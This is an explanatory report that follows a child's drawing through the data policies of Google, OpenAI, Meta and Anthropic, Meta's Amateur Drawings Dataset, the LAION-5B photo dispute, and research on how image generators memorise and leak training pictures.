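When Maya's father uploads her crayon drawing to Gemini, the Keep Activity setting on his Google account largely determines how long Google keeps the picture and whether Google may train on it. The August 2026 version of Google's privacy hub for Gemini explains what happens in each case and covers uploaded pictures, typed prompts and finished stories.

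### The father's account

| Time since the upload | Keep Activity on | Keep Activity off, or a temporary chat |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Google saves the drawing, prompt and story in his activity record and may use them for training | Google stores them with his account but leaves them out of the record |
| 24 hours | No change | Gemini stops using them as context for new answers |
| 72 hours | No change | The normal storage period ends |
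| 18 months | Google deletes the chat, unless he has chosen a different period | Nothing left to delete, unless he sent feedback |
| Later | Copies that human reviewers have seen last up to three years | Copies that he sent with feedback last up to three years |

The father can change the automatic deletion period from 18 months to three or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. He can also delete the chat himself at any time. If he turns Keep Activity off, he still has to delete his old chats separately.

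Google also uses its Lens software to identify what uploaded images show and read any text in them. The text on Maya's drawing includes her name and school.

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, see a subset of the saved Gemini chats. Google doesn't say how large the subset is. Reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones for the models to learn from. Before a contractor sees a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account.

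This protects the father's identity, but it also means he can't delete the reviewed copy, which still shows Maya's name and school. The copy survives even if he deletes the chat because, according to Google, it is no longer connected to his account. Google also keeps related data such as the language, device type and general location. It widens the location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, but that hides little if the drawing names the school.

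Google doesn't specify when the three years begin. If they begin at the review, and a reviewer sees the chat just before it is deleted at 18 months, a copy could last until four and a half years after the upload, when Maya would be eleven.

With Keep Activity off, the father may have to upload the drawing again if he comes back two days later to ask for a different ending. He also has to be careful with the feedback buttons. If he reports a bad answer because the story turned Maya's grandmother into a witch, Google collects his comment along with the last 24 hours of his chats and anything he uploaded in them, including the drawing. Trained staff review this material, and Google may use it to improve its AI models. Google describes this feedback exception for chats held with Keep Activity off, but says without qualification that it doesn't train on temporary chats, although it keeps them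 partly to process feedback.

With either option, Google still uses human reviewers to help protect itself, its users and the public, and it may keep some data longer for security or legal reasons. Gemini's settings also don't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services.

### Maya's own account and the school's account

Suppose Maya sends the drawing herself, from a supervised account on which her father has allowed Gemini. Google doesn't offer the Keep Activity setting to users under 13 (the age is different in some countries). Together with the main privacy hub, this suggests that Google treats her drawing like an adult's upload with the setting off, storing it for 72 hours and not using it for training unless someone sends feedback.

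That is an inference, because Google's help page for parents mentions neither training nor a retention period for children's chats. In Google's *Family Link privacy guide for children & teens*, the version for ages six to eight doesn't mention AI training either. It says that Google uses information to improve its apps and make new ones, for example by fixing something broken or learning how people use existing apps. That wording is general enough that it doesn't rule out training.

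Google encourages children to report inappropriate or incorrect answers or mark them as bad responses. If the adult feedback rules apply to supervised accounts, a child who does this would send reviewers her drawing and the previous day's chats. Google also asks parents to remind children not to share their address, school name or family information. Maya's drawing shows her family and includes her school's name, and a seven-year-old might not realise that a picture can break this rule.

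The same drawing therefore probably gets stronger protection when uploaded from Maya's account than from her father's. Google's defaults depend on the account holder's age, so they don't become stricter when her father types that the artist is seven.

Supervised accounts can't use Gemini in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A seven-year-old in Dublin can't upload a drawing from her own supervised account, but her mother can upload it from an adult account, where the adult rules apply.

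Google says that separate data-handling terms may apply to school accounts, so a parent can't assume that the 18-month, three-year or 72-hour periods apply to a drawing that a teacher uploads through the school's account.

OpenAI also treats institutional accounts differently from personal ones. By default, it does not train on material from ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions, although an institution can choose to share data. The institution's administrators also decide how long to keep chats. If a teacher uploads a photo of Maya's drawing to a ChatGPT Edu account, the institution's settings apply. If she uses her personal ChatGPT account, her own settings apply, and Maya's father has no control over the settings in either case.

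### Moving the picture between products

A photograph of a drawing may already be in Google Photos. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, the company doesn't use personal data stored in Google Photos to train any generative AI models outside that service. This doesn't rule out training models that work inside Photos.

If Maya's father shares the photograph with Gemini, Gemini's rules apply to the shared copy. The original in his gallery remains under the Google Photos rules, even though Google owns both products. If Keep Activity is on, Google may use the shared copy for training and show it to reviewers.

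He can also connect his whole Photos library to Gemini so that Gemini can search it. Google says it doesn't train models outside Photos directly on the images in a connected library, but it may train on summaries, inferences and newly generated media based on them. A summary might record that a girl called Maya drew her grandmother in a hospital bed. Google could then train on that sentence without training on the drawing, and the family might find the sentence more sensitive than the picture.

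Flow, Google's film-making tool, has different rules from Gemini. Under Flow's May 2026 privacy notice, Google keeps uploads until the user deletes them, rather than for 18 months, and keeps human-reviewed copies for up to 18 months instead of three years. Turning off Keep Activity in Gemini doesn't change Flow's "Help improve Flow" setting, so a parent who has opted out of training in one product may not have opted out in the other.

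Gemini lets users import their chats from other AI services, and Google may train on them. If Maya's father turned training off at OpenAI and later imports his old chats into Gemini, his OpenAI setting won't apply to the imported copies.

### ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a personal account keeps chats until the user deletes them, with no equivalent of Google's 18-month automatic deletion. After a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it needs to keep the chat for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. The last exception resembles Google's rule for reviewed copies, but OpenAI gives no maximum retention period for it.

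ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file in a separate Library. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the Library copy, so the drawing might remain there after Maya's father deletes the conversation.

By default, OpenAI can train on images and files uploaded to personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers only new conversations. As at Google, feedback can override an opt-out, because a thumbs up or thumbs down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but it doesn't explain whether these would catch a name written on a drawing.

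OpenAI's staff and contractors may look at a user's content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, fix faults, handle legal matters and improve models. Opting out of training stops only the reviews meant to improve models. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days, compared with 72 hours at Google.

OpenAI automatically places users in a separate teen version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026). The teen version has stronger content protections, but the default on training is the same as for adults. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that when a parent links an account to a teenager's, the setting that allows training on the teenager's conversations is initially on. The parent can turn it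 off, and the teenager can't turn it back on while the accounts are linked. But the teenager can unlink them at any time, which ends the parent's control. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* recommends turning the training setting off.

OpenAI says in its *US privacy policy* that it doesn't knowingly collect personal data from children under 13. If someone reports that a young child has provided such data, OpenAI will investigate and delete it "if appropriate". Because this covers data that children provide, and Maya's drawing comes from her father, OpenAI doesn't clearly promise to delete it, even though everything in the picture is about her.

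### Meta's use of public posts and phone galleries

Meta can train on a child's drawing even if nobody has sent it to an AI feature. In September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. She said Meta didn't use posts from the accounts of under-18s, but accepted that it would use a public photograph of a child if a parent had posted it. By the same reasoning, it could use a public photograph of a child's drawing.

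The exclusion for young people therefore protects teenagers who post their own pictures, but not a seven-year-old whose mother posts her pictures. Meta also makes teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. Maya is too young for an Instagram account, so the privacy of her drawing depends on her mother's settings.

In 2025 Meta extended this training to the public posts of adults in the EU and their questions to its assistant, Meta AI, and gave them a form for objecting. American users had no equivalent form but could make their accounts private. Meta's terms for its AI services also allow human review of conversations.

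In mid-2025 Facebook began asking some users to allow "cloud processing" of the photographs on their phones, including ones they had not posted. Landymore, in *Meta Is Being Incredibly Sketchy About Training Its AI*, reports that Facebook would regularly upload pictures from the phone's camera roll to its servers and use them to suggest recaps and AI restylings. The AI terms that users had to accept allowed Meta to analyse the pictures, including facial features, and to "retain and use" what people shared.

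A parent who accepted would no longer choose each upload. Photographs of the children and their drawings would go to Meta along with everything else. Meta said it retrieved 30 days' worth of unpublished pictures at a time, although suggestions on themes such as graduations could draw on older ones.

Landymore saw the offer as a likely step towards training AI on private photographs. Meta's spokespeople replied that the feature was optional, that only the user saw the suggestions, and that the company did not use the pictures to improve its AI models "in this test". They made no commitment about later versions.

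The later version came in October 2025, when Meta launched the feature across the United States and Canada. Meta said it wouldn't use camera-roll pictures to improve its AI unless people edited them with its AI tools or shared them. Under that promise, Meta wouldn't train on a drawing that just stays in the camera roll, but it might if Maya's mother accepts a suggestion to turn the drawing into a cartoon.

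### The Muse Image dispute

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside Meta AI. At first, users could type the name of a public Instagram account and have the generator use that account's pictures as source material. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reported that Meta had switched this on by default.

The feature covered adults' public accounts. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta didn't notify people when someone made an image with their likeness, and that anyone who objected had to opt out. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people.

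That defence addressed what users might make, but the critics objected mainly to the lack of permission. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said that only a clear and conspicuous opt-in would be acceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Many of the critics spoke for actors and other performers, whose careers depend on their faces. But a parent's public account may also contain many pictures of children, and limiting the feature to adults' accounts did not by itself exclude those pictures.

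Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, saying in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". People can still upload and combine photographs in Muse Image, so a relative who has saved a picture of Maya holding her drawing can still use it there, but can no longer fetch it by typing her mother's account name.

Meta's withdrawal of the feature may not have removed images that people had already made. While the feature was running, CyberInsider reported that neither turning off reuse nor making the account private deleted existing AI images. Meta did not mention those images in its update announcing the end of the feature.

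The withdrawal also did not end Meta's training on public posts, which is separate from Muse Image's use of a picture only as a reference for one user's request. A parent who followed the news in July might reasonably, but mistakenly, have thought that Meta had stopped all use of public Instagram pictures for AI.

### How the companies compare

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, links storage to training more directly than the others. Under consumer terms it announced in August 2025, users choose whether to allow training. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and otherwise applies a 30-day retention period. It asked existing users to choose in a pop-up window with the training switch already on. Its consumer service is for adults only.

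The table covers personal accounts. Anthropic's column gives its 2025 terms, and some of Meta's entries also rest on statements from 2024 and 2025.

| | Google (Gemini) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Meta | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default training use | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Yes | Yes, for adults' public posts and for Meta AI chats | User decides, with the switch initially on |
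| Opt-out | Keep Activity or temporary chat | Data controls or temporary chat | Private account for posts; objection form in the EU | Privacy settings |
| Human review | A subset of chats; safety review continues after opting out | For safety, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | Allowed under its AI terms | To enforce its rules, or after feedback |
| Retention | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; reviewed copies up to three years | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | No fixed period in the AI terms | Up to five years with training allowed; otherwise 30 days |
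| Minimum age | 13 in the United States, or younger with a supervised account | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Treatment of minors | No Keep Activity under 13 | Training on by default for linked teenagers; parent can turn it off | Teen accounts private by default; public posts from under-18s' accounts left out of training | No accounts |

A parent can get the shortest stated storage period by using a temporary Gemini chat or turning Keep Activity off, and by not submitting feedback in either case. The last row of the table covers only children and teenagers who have accounts, so it would not help Maya's father at any of the four companies.

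### What a published policy can prove

A privacy policy is good evidence of what a company allows itself to do. When Google says it may train on saved chats, it reserves the right to do so, but this doesn't show that it has trained on any particular drawing. Developers select and filter their data, so most pictures may never reach a training set, but the father can't check what happened to his daughter's.

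Promises not to do something are harder to verify from outside. Maya's father can see that a chat has disappeared from his history, but he can't inspect Google's servers, backups or contractors' computers. Regulators and courts can demand internal records, and American regulators can act against a company that breaks its published promises, which gives companies a reason to keep them.

User complaints can suggest that something has gone wrong, but they rarely establish what. The OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* includes an AI-written summary about Kalie Robins, an American mother who posted a video of her daughter on Instagram. Meta AI then suggested questions that reportedly revealed details about her children, including some connected with deleted photographs. If the account is accurate, Meta may have kept information after the photographs were deleted,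 or it may have drawn on captions, comments or other posts that were still online. An AI-written summary of one mother's experience is not enough to determine which.

Policies also change. Meta rewrote its Muse Image announcement when it withdrew the Instagram feature, so a parent who reads the page today won't find the original description. Ownership can change too, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows personal data to pass to a successor in a merger, sale or bankruptcy.

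A court order can prevent a company from following its own deletion policy. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats as possible evidence in a lawsuit that The New York Times had brought over OpenAI's use of the newspaper's articles. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered even chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. If Maya's father had uploaded her drawing that June and deleted the chat the same evening, OpenAI would still have kept a copy, even though he could no longer see the chat.

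The order covered free and paid personal accounts but not ChatGPT Edu, so a drawing that a teacher uploaded and then deleted through a school's Edu account would still have been deleted on the normal schedule. OpenAI opposed the order, and its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September in a secure system that only a small legal and security team could access.

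## How Meta turned uploaded drawings into a public dataset

Maya's father has no way to check whether Google or OpenAI has trained on her drawing. But Meta published a fairly detailed account of what it did with uploads to one tool, the Animated Drawings demo. Its researchers collected drawings through the demo from December 2021, filtered them, and in April 2023 released 178,166 of them as the Amateur Drawings Dataset. Smith and colleagues, the Meta researchers who described the system in 2023, counted the pictures at each step. The demo was an earlier research project with its own terms, so their account doesn't show how Meta treats uploads to its current products.

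### How the demo animated a figure

The software first uses an object detector to draw a box around the human figure. The detector had learned from photographs of real objects, so it needed examples of drawings. According to Meta AI's launch post (2021), the team asked colleagues to share their children's artwork and received about 1,000 drawings. The first drawings used to train the system therefore came from the children of Meta employees.

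The software then cuts the figure out using ordinary image processing, with no trained model. It picks out the drawn lines, closes small gaps in them, and fills the box with colour from the edges inward. It treats whatever the colour doesn't reach as the figure. This works well on a clean outline but can fail if the paper is wrinkled or another character is too close.

A second trained model then marks joints such as the shoulders, elbows and knees. The software lays a flexible mesh over the cut-out figure, fits a skeleton to the joints and bends the figure to follow a real person's recorded movements. Children often draw a head from the front and feet from the side, so the software chooses a viewpoint separately for the upper and lower body.

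Users could correct the box around the figure, its outline and the position of its joints before the drawing was animated. Moving a misplaced elbow back onto the arm, for example, improved the animation. If a parent had agreed to let Meta keep the picture, the correction also gave the company a labelled example to train on, so the family was contributing some unpaid labelling work as well as the drawing.

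### From 3.5 million uploads to 178,166 drawings

Smith (2023) reports in *First-of-its-kind open source project brings your animated drawings to life* that the team originally hoped to collect 10,000 drawings. Users uploaded 6.7 million images to the demo in its first nine months, but the dataset includes only images uploaded by 20 April 2022, about four months after the launch.

| Stage | Images left | Share of the previous stage |
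|---|---|---|
| Uploaded by 20 April 2022 | Over 3.5 million | – |
| Uploader agreed to research use | 1.7 million | About 49% |
| Left after clustering and removal of duplicates | 471,405 | About 28% |
| Reviewed by contractors | 283,146 | 60% |
| Kept and published | 178,166 | 63% |

Many of the uploads were not amateur drawings. Smith mentions company logos, stuffed animals, pets and action figures. The researchers used clustering software, which groups similar-looking images without anyone labeling them first, to find and discard unsuitable material, including photographs of real people.

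An outside agency then checked the remaining images by eye. According to Meta AI's *A new, unique AI dataset for animating amateur drawings* (2023), each image had to be a freehand drawing on paper with at least one full-body humanlike figure, and it could not contain copyrighted characters or anything private or vulgar. The reviewers mostly spoke English, so they also excluded pictures with words in other languages, in case the words were inappropriate.

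Meta had permission to keep about 1.5 million pictures for research that it did not publish. They were the images that the software or the contractors rejected, plus 188,259 that passed the software filters but that the contractors never reviewed. Meta doesn't explain in its announcements what happened to these pictures or to those uploaded after 20 April 2022. The nine-month count includes about 3.2 million of the later uploads. If people kept agreeing to research use at the same rate, Meta would have had permission to keep roughly another 1.5 million pictures.

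### Identifying details in the pictures

The contractors reviewed 283,146 images and rejected 104,980. Personally identifiable information was the reason for 20% of the rejections, or about 21,000 images, which is 7.4% of all those reviewed. At that rate, if a teacher uploaded one drawing from each of 25 students, about two would contain identifying information.

Meta AI wrote in its 2023 post that participants had shared their drawings "in a de-identified manner". This is true in that the demo required no account, so no Facebook names were attached to the drawings. But contractors still found identifying information in thousands of them.

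If the 188,259 unreviewed images resembled the reviewed ones, about 14,000 of them also contained identifying information. This estimate assumes that the contractors reviewed the images in no particular order. The proportion among all 3.5 million uploads was probably higher than 7.4%, because the software had removed photographs of real people before the contractors' review.

The figure also doesn't show which personal details the contractors found. A first name in the corner poses a very different risk from a full address on an envelope, and either may belong to someone other than the child who made the drawing. If the contractors recorded only one reason for each rejection, some pictures they rejected as vulgar or badly framed may also have contained personal details.

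The figure also doesn't show how many identifying details the contractors missed. If they overlooked one in twenty of the pictures containing such details, about 1,100 of those pictures would have gone into the public dataset. The real number could be much smaller or larger, and someone would have to check a sample of the published images to find out.

The published images also include more than the drawn figures. Meta AI promoted the dataset partly for its realism, including shadows, crumpled paper and "background elements". This helps researchers whose software has to handle real photographs, but some of what surrounded a drawing when a parent photographed it may now be public too.

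### What the uploaders agreed to

Meta described the research option as voluntary. Smith writes that parents could let the company keep the picture and its labels, and that refusing did not affect how the tool worked. However, the news site Voicebot reported in *Meta Teaches Doodles to Dance With Open-Source Generative AI Project* (2023) that people could upload a drawing provided they consented to its use in training.

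Only about half of the 3.5 million uploaded images came with consent. This supports Meta's account, because all of them would have come with consent if it had been a condition of uploading. The share is also much closer to the agreement rate that Johnson and colleagues found with an opt-in box than to the rate they found with an opt-out box. That is only weak evidence of a real opt-in, because the settings were different.

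It is less clear what people thought they were opting into. On launch day Meta told parents they could have a drawing "used to continue to teach the AI model". Smith later described the purpose as future research. According to the demo's explanatory text, as reproduced in WaytoAGI's *ANIMATED DRAWINGS*, users could choose to contribute the image to a public dataset. A parent might be happy for Meta to train its model on a child's drawing, but not for strangers to download it.

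WaytoAGI's copy is undated. A blog post from May 2023, *AI Animation Generator FREE* (2023), paraphrases much the same text, but Meta had stopped selecting pictures for the dataset more than a year earlier. Neither page shows what parents saw on the screen between December 2021 and April 2022. Meta wasn't hiding its plan, since it announced at launch that it hoped to release the data, but a parent who followed a link from a friend's post may never have read the announcement.

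Meta did not record the artists' ages or document the children's own agreement, so nobody can tell how many of the 178,166 drawings came from children, or how many of those children were old enough to be asked. Some of the drawings are probably by adults.

The uploader was not always a parent either. The demo's text referred to "your or your child's drawing", which leaves out pupils, but Outils Tice's *Animated Drawings. Animate the drawings of your students* (2021) recommended the tool to teachers four days after the launch. A teacher who followed this advice and ticked the research box could have added a pupil's drawing to the dataset without the family knowing. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

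Few people seem to have worried about this at the time. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, wrote that the tool was unlikely to "incur the wrath of regulators".

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) obtained a parent's consent and the child's assent when they built *KidsArtBench*, a more recent dataset. They collected 1,046 artworks by Chinese children aged 5 to 15, mostly through schools, to test how well AI models evaluate children's art. Their forms covered the purpose of the research, the conditions of release and the right to withdraw. They excluded items with identifying marks, removed signatures by hand and replaced exact ages with age bands. Their terms forbid anyone to try to re-identify the children.

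Ye and colleagues needed a relationship with the families to do this, and they had fewer than 1% as many pictures as Meta. Meta's approach had its own privacy advantage because the company didn't need to learn who the families were, but that also meant it could not easily go back to them with a question.

In the demo's text, Meta promised to delete a drawing after "a short period of time" if the user did not contribute it, but the text described no way to withdraw a contributed drawing. A parent who changed their mind would probably have to find their child's drawing among the 178,166 in the dataset and persuade Meta that their child drew it. Meta could then delete its own copy, but not any copies that other people had downloaded.

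Ecosyste.ms lists the project's software under an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the licence notice. Meta's announcements name no separate licence for the drawings and set no conditions like the Chinese project's ban on re-identification. It is also unclear what Meta could license, since the copyright in a drawing normally belongs to the child who made it.

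### Whether Meta needed so many drawings

European law generally requires companies to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. Smith and colleagues ran their training experiments to guide other developers, not to answer a legal question, but the results roughly indicate how many drawings the demo needed.

Meta's researchers trained the system on different amounts of data and counted how often it animated a test drawing successfully without human correction. It succeeded on 39.4% of the drawings with 2,500 cleaned training examples and on 40.6% with 177,666 noisier ones, about 71 times as many. Both percentages are consistent with a test set of 500 drawings, which is also how many drawings in the full dataset were left out of the larger training set. If that was the test set, the larger training set produced a net gain of six successful animations, a difference that could easily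 be due to chance.

The rate of fully automatic success understates how much the larger collection helped, because it counts only drawings for which every step worked. The gain was greater in pose estimation, the step that finds the joints. The step that cuts out the figure does not learn from examples, so another million drawings would not have improved it. According to *ChildlikeSHAPES* (Srivastava, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the original researchers reported that this step worked less than half the time.

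The comparison also mixes the effects of label quantity and label quality. The labels in the large set came from users who wanted to see a drawing dance and had little reason to place every joint precisely. Smith and colleagues' result shows that a small set of careful labels can nearly match a huge set of rough ones on the overall task, but not how well 177,666 careful labels would have done.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a harder task, in which software has to label every part of a figure, including the eyes and mouth. They measured the average overlap between the software's regions and those drawn by human annotators. It rose from 40.3% with 500 training drawings to 51.5% with 4,000, but only to 54.8% with 14,000.

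Some of this work may be possible without training on children's drawings. In *SPECSIA*, Kim, Yoon and Yoo (2026) trained software to clean up 3D animations of drawings, using 14,980 pairs of images made from ready-made cartoon characters. They used only 20 characters from Meta's dataset, to test whether the result carried over to real drawings. Meta AI had considered artificial drawings but worried that they would lack the creases, glare and rubbed-out lines found in photographs of real drawings. That concern matters more for finding a figure on crumpled paper than for SPECSIA's task, which starts after the figure has been turned into a 3D model.

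These results suggest that a few thousand well-labelled drawings would have been enough for the demo, and that Meta had no technical need to keep 1.7 million. But the researchers could not have known in advance where the gains would level off. They also wanted to give other researchers a varied collection, which has no obvious size limit. Still, they could have stopped asking for permission to keep pictures once they had several times the 10,000 they originally wanted.

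### What researchers did with the drawings

The most extensive reuse came from Meta itself. Srivastava and colleagues took a random sample of 20,400 images from the dataset, cropped each one to the figure, had people check them again and kept 16,075. Professional annotators then marked 25 kinds of body part and facial feature on every drawing. A public dataset of 20,400 images would have been enough for this project too.

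Researchers used the labelled drawings to train several models. One generates new eyes and mouths in the style of a child's original, so that the drawn figure can appear to speak in time with a recording. A parent who agreed in 2022 to help Meta's software animate drawings might see this as the same purpose or a new one. The generated faces are cartoons, so this use adds little to the risk that someone will identify a child.

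Each cropped drawing in ChildlikeSHAPES kept its original file name, so anyone with both datasets can match it to the full photograph. Cropping normally helps privacy by removing much of the background, but it doesn't protect anyone whose original picture is still available. The file names could also help families. If Meta removed a drawing at a parent's request, it could publish the file name so that other researchers would know which copy to delete.

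Outside researchers have used smaller numbers of drawings. *DrawingSpinUp* (Zhou et al., 2024) used some to test a method for animating flat characters in three dimensions. *From Rigging to Waving* (2025) used DrawingSpinUp to animate 174 drawings from Meta's dataset and a second collection, then trained a video-generating model on the animations. Deleting a drawing that a parent had uploaded would not have changed the trained model.

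It is hard to tell how many people hold copies of the dataset. Ecosyste.ms recorded 920 copies, or "forks", of the project's code in October 2024, but these do not include the drawings. The code takes up only 108 megabytes, which would be about 600 bytes for each of the 178,166 pictures, far too little for a photograph. The forks do show that many developers were interested in the software, which they can run on their own computers.

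### The demo since the release

Teachers were still using the demo after Meta released the dataset. Edutopia's *AI Tool Demo* (2024) reported that some pupils were so keen to make drawings for the demo that their pencil grip had improved. It did not mention the research option or parents' permission.

Outils Tice updated its guide in May 2026 and still linked to the demo, which suggests the site was available then, though people often update a page without testing every link. The May 2023 blog post paraphrases the most recent terms that can be dated even approximately: no Facebook account, a short retention period, and an optional contribution to a public dataset. Anyone using the demo now would need to read the current wording before ticking the box.

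Closing the demo would not affect pictures that Meta has already released. Kim and colleagues were still using some of them in July 2026, more than four years after the families uploaded them.

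## What a trained model keeps of children's pictures

Anyone can search Meta's published dataset for a particular drawing, but it is much harder to find out what remains of a picture in a model trained on it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch and LAION, a German non-profit, disagreed about this in 2024, after Human Rights Watch found photographs of children in LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion images on the web. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, LAION's database was a source for leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

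### The dispute over LAION-5B

LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions, not image files. Developers download the pictures from those addresses and train models on the pictures and captions. Human Rights Watch found links to 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states. Its *Australia* reports links to another 190 photos, of children from all of Australia's states and territories. In each case the group had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the list, or fewer than 5,850 images. Some captions and web addresses included the child's name, and many of the photos did not turn up in an ordinary online search.

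One of the Australian photos shows two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a colourful mural. Its caption gave their full names, ages and the name of their preschool in Perth, while the mural alone would probably not have identified anyone.

*Children's Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*, a Just Security article about the same research, gives a more exact sample size of 600 images, of which 41 (about 7%) were children's photos. It doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 600. If they looked where family photos were likely to be, the share in the whole list would be much lower. The counts therefore establish a minimum number of identifiable children, but they can't be scaled up to 5.85 billion images.

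LAION confirmed that the list included the photos and promised to remove them, but disputed that models trained on the list could reproduce personal data verbatim. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the web, and that doing so was the best protection. This is little help to parents who don't know that a school has posted a picture.

LAION had already withdrawn the list in December 2023, when a Stanford researcher reported it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries. It had removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse images and the 399 links Human Rights Watch had sent, although it said only some of the 399 led to private information. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed the removal. By then it had counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian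 children.

The new list didn't change copies of the old one or pictures that developers had already downloaded, and LAION could only urge people to switch. Human Rights Watch also noted that removing images from the list could not remove what existing models had learned from them, and that AI companies' private datasets remain unexamined. LAION's claim about reproduction therefore still matters for every model trained before the clean-up.

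### How an image generator memorises a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. During training, software mixes each picture with random noise, which looks like the static on an old television:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of *a* ranges from 1, which leaves the picture untouched, to 0, which leaves only noise. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and predicts the noise. The software measures the average squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that difference. To create a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt.

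An early version of Stable Diffusion had 890 million internal numbers, and its developers trained it on 160 million images. That is fewer than six numbers per image, while a 512-by-512-pixel picture contains nearly 800,000. The model therefore can't store every picture. It mostly learns patterns that many pictures share, such as the texture of crayon or the way children draw a house.

A model can memorise a picture that is repeated in its training data, meaning that it can reproduce the picture closely. If the same picture appears hundreds of times, each appearance changes the model's numbers in much the same way, until reproducing that picture becomes an effective way to reduce the error. *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, 2023) found that repeating a picture together with its caption contributed to memorisation, while repeating the picture alone did not, and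 sometimes reduced it.

A model is also more likely to memorize unusual pictures. Other training examples do little to help it predict them, so it can reduce its error only by learning their particular details. A crayon drawing of a family might be unusual in a collection of product photographs, but not in one with thousands of children's drawings.

### What researchers have extracted

Researchers test for memorisation by trying to extract training images, which means getting a model to produce a near-copy of a picture without including the picture in the prompt. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total. Because a generator normally produces a different picture each time, they looked for captions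 that gave at least ten nearly identical results and compared those results with the training images.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 94 near-copies of training images in Stable Diffusion's output by a strict measure of pixel differences, or 109 including copies recognised by eye. The model copied images most often when they appeared at least 100 times in the training data. More than half of the copied images were photographs of a recognisable person.

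LAION was therefore wrong if it meant that no model trained on its data could reproduce a photograph of a person. But 109 is only about 0.03% of the 350,000 images, which the researchers had chosen because they were the most likely to be memorised. Most of the children's photos had been seen by few people and may have appeared in the list only once. Human Rights Watch did not show that any model could reproduce one of them, so LAION may well have been right about those pictures.

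Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract unusual images. They recovered none of the 10,000 they tried from Stable Diffusion. From Imagen, a larger Google model, they recovered three of 500, even though each had appeared only once in the training data. They attributed the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, smaller dataset and longer training.

Later researchers have found partial copying that a search for whole-image copies would miss. Online shops often paste many different designs onto the same product photograph. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) tried 108 short product phrases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and 43 produced at least one copied scene. On one model, the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person.

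These were ordinary requests, and a user would have had no reason to expect a real person's face. The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1 and found some copying, but less. If a grandmother orders a mug printed with Maya's drawing and the shop puts a preview online, a model trained on the shop's pictures is more likely to memorise the mug than the drawing.

Other generators, called autoregressive, build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before, much as a chat model produces words. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave three such models the beginnings of training images and had the models complete them. They extracted 698 images from one model, 36 from another and five from the third, with only 5,000 attempts. The method requires part of the original picture, so a stranger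 who had never seen Maya's drawing could not extract it this way.

### Whether a parent could find out

A parent may want to know whether a company trained a model on their child's drawing. Researchers have developed membership tests to check this. A positive result suggests that the drawing was in the training data, but not that the model can reproduce it.

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a picture was in an image generator's training data, using only ordinary access to the generator. The test rewords the picture's caption in many ways, has the generator make pictures from each version, and measures how closely they resemble the original. If the picture was in the training data, small changes to the wording should affect the resemblance less.

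The test worked only slightly better than chance on single images. Given one training image and one other image, it would pick out the training image about 66% of the time on three early versions of Stable Diffusion and 67% on version 3.5. When set to wrongly flag at most 5% of other images, it caught 14% to 18% of the training images.

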